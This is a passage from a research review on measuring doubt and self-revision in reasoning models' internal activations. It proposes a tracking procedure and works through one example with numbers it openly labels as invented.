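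To correct for trace length, the researchers estimated the directness expected at each length and used only the difference from it. On 500 competitive programming problems, this changed the median correlation between difficulty and directness in six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41, meaning that traces on harder problems tended to be more direct for their length. In the matching ordinary models, the corrected correlation was close to zero (−0.04). The contrast between reasoning and ordinary models was weaker in maths (+0.05 against −0.11) and nearly absent in logic problems (+0.26 against +0.24). The size of the effect also depended on the correction method.

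In the four R1-derived models, the link between difficulty and directness on programming problems went together with more strategy shifting and uncertainty monitoring. This may be surprising, since abandoning an approach sounds like a detour. The researchers compared rates per problem, so the result doesn't show where the path of the representations goes at the moment of a revision. That path could turn sharply at each revision and still end far from where it started.

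Length causes a similar difficulty for the method in *UPAIR* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2026; a different Yan from the one who studied reflection directions). Low uncertainty could mean either a sound conclusion or a confident error, and activations could stop changing because the model has finished or because it is stuck. The method therefore tracks both signals, and calls a trace stagnant if uncertainty about the answer stays high after the activations have stopped changing. This flagged 64.3 per cent of wrong traces and 5.4 per cent of right ones.

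However, they measure change with the average activation over the entire text so far. If 50 tokens are added to a text of 500, they make up about 9 per cent of the new average, but only 1 per cent if the text has 5,000. The measure therefore shrinks as a trace gets longer, whatever the model is doing, and the traces classed as stagnant may mostly be long ones in which uncertainty remains high. The uncertainty estimate also comes from a separate, smaller model that reads the trace, so it can't detect doubt that the reasoning model hasn't written down.

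### A proposed tracking procedure

None of these studies tests whether a direction for doubt becomes active before a natural revision. The procedure proposed below combines their methods and adds the controls they lack.

1. *Fit the directions on other problems.* Take all activations from the last token of a sentence, so that the kind of token stays the same. For the doubt direction, subtract sentences after which the model reports high confidence from those after which it reports low confidence, using only sentences that no revision follows. For the revision direction, subtract sentences followed by ordinary reasoning from those directly before a revision, matched for reported confidence. Without these restrictions, each direction would contain some of the other.

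2. *Align the readings to the start of each revision.* Have judges mark the first sentence that abandons an answer or approach, and keep only the cases on which they agree. "Wait" alone isn't enough. Then project the sentence ends before and after it onto both directions. Avoid smoothing that averages over later sentences, because it would make the revision seem to begin too early.

3. *Match the comparison sentences for position and length.* Compare an answer that the model goes on to revise with answers that it keeps, at a similar point in traces of similar length, preferably on the same problem. Position matters because right and wrong traces revise at different times. On one set of competition problems, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that the first backtracking, under a moderately strict definition, came after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones.

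4. *Repeat everything with shuffled labels.* Each shuffle gives a sham direction and a sham time course. The real time course is informative only if few of the sham ones show an equally early rise.

5. *Check that the directions stay valid late in the trace.* Fit them separately on early, middle and late sentences and compare the results.

6. *Intervene.* Return to the point where doubt rises, remove the excess and let the model continue. Compare the result with removing equally long sham vectors.

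For step 5, Nwadike and colleagues provide a suitable measure. If u₁ to u_K are directions of length 1 from K positions, and m is the length of their average, the mean cosine between different positions is

(K × m² − 1) / (K − 1)

If the unit-length directions from five positions have an average of length 0.8, the mean cosine between pairs of them is (5 × 0.64 − 1) / 4 = 0.55. In one study of a small model, difference-in-means directions for a correct final answer were more stable across positions than probe weights. Directions in the attention heads were also more stable than those in the residual stream, where most studies of doubt and backtracking find theirs. A low mean cosine may just reflect noise, so researchers should compare it with the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the data at the same position. If the directions do change across positions, researchers should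 use the direction from late positions for late revisions.

### One revision with invented numbers

In a hypothetical version of the trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the model never writes "I'm not completely sure about that". Comparison sentences in this hypothetical example have an average doubt reading of 2.0 (standard deviation 0.5) and an average revision reading of 1.0 (standard deviation 0.4). The "score" columns give the number of standard deviations above the comparison average.

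| End of sentence | Doubt reading | Doubt score | Revision reading | Revision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 of 6. | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.25 |
| So the answer is 41. | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 12 is in both lists, so I have counted it twice. | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Wait, adding the two counts can't work. | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

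The second row is the important one because the doubt reading is already high when the model has written 41, before the text contains any sign of trouble. The revision reading is still normal at that point. By the third row, the double counting is visible in the text, so a high reading there could be a response to what the model has written.

If 30 of 1,000 sham directions give a doubt score of at least 2.6 after "41", the rise is unlikely to be an artefact of the method. The pattern in one revision could still be a coincidence, so the researcher would need to find it across a few hundred revisions. Noise can also affect which signal appears to rise first. If the revision reading varied more among the comparison sentences, it would take longer to stand out, even if both signals began to rise at the same moment. To correct for this, the researcher could add noise to the doubt reading until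 both directions separate their own examples equally well, then check whether doubt still rises first.

To intervene, the researcher returns to the end of "So the answer is 41" and has the model continue 100 times without steering. It revises the answer in 70 of these continuations. The doubt reading is 1.3 units above the comparison average, so the researcher subtracts 1.3 units of the doubt direction. This keeps the change within the normal range, whereas subtracting a vector as long as the whole activation would not. If the model now revises in only 45 of 100 continuations, but still in 68 of 100 when the researcher subtracts sham vectors instead, doubt contributes to the revision. The drop from 70 to 45 is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

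Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Result across many revisions | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Doubt rises before any written sign of trouble, more than at answers the model keeps, and removing it makes revisions rarer | Doubt precedes correction and helps to cause it |
| The same early rise, but removing it changes nothing | Doubt precedes correction, but something else may trigger it |
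| Doubt rises just as much at answers the model keeps | The reading reflects proposing an answer |
| Doubt and revision both rise only once the error is visible in the text | Both may be responses to the visible error |
| Doubt rises only after "Wait" | The reading probably reflects the model's own words |

Interpreting the second row requires some caution because the model may also represent the same doubt along other directions, so that removing one direction has little effect.

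The answer may also differ between the two routes to self-correction that Kim and colleagues propose, so the researcher should analyse them separately. Corrections that follow a visible contradiction should produce the fourth result, and those without a visible cause should produce the first. More than four in five of the traces that Cheng and colleagues sampled contained only one answer, so collecting 200 changes of answer would take over 1,000 traces, and splitting those changes by route would leave fewer for each analysis.
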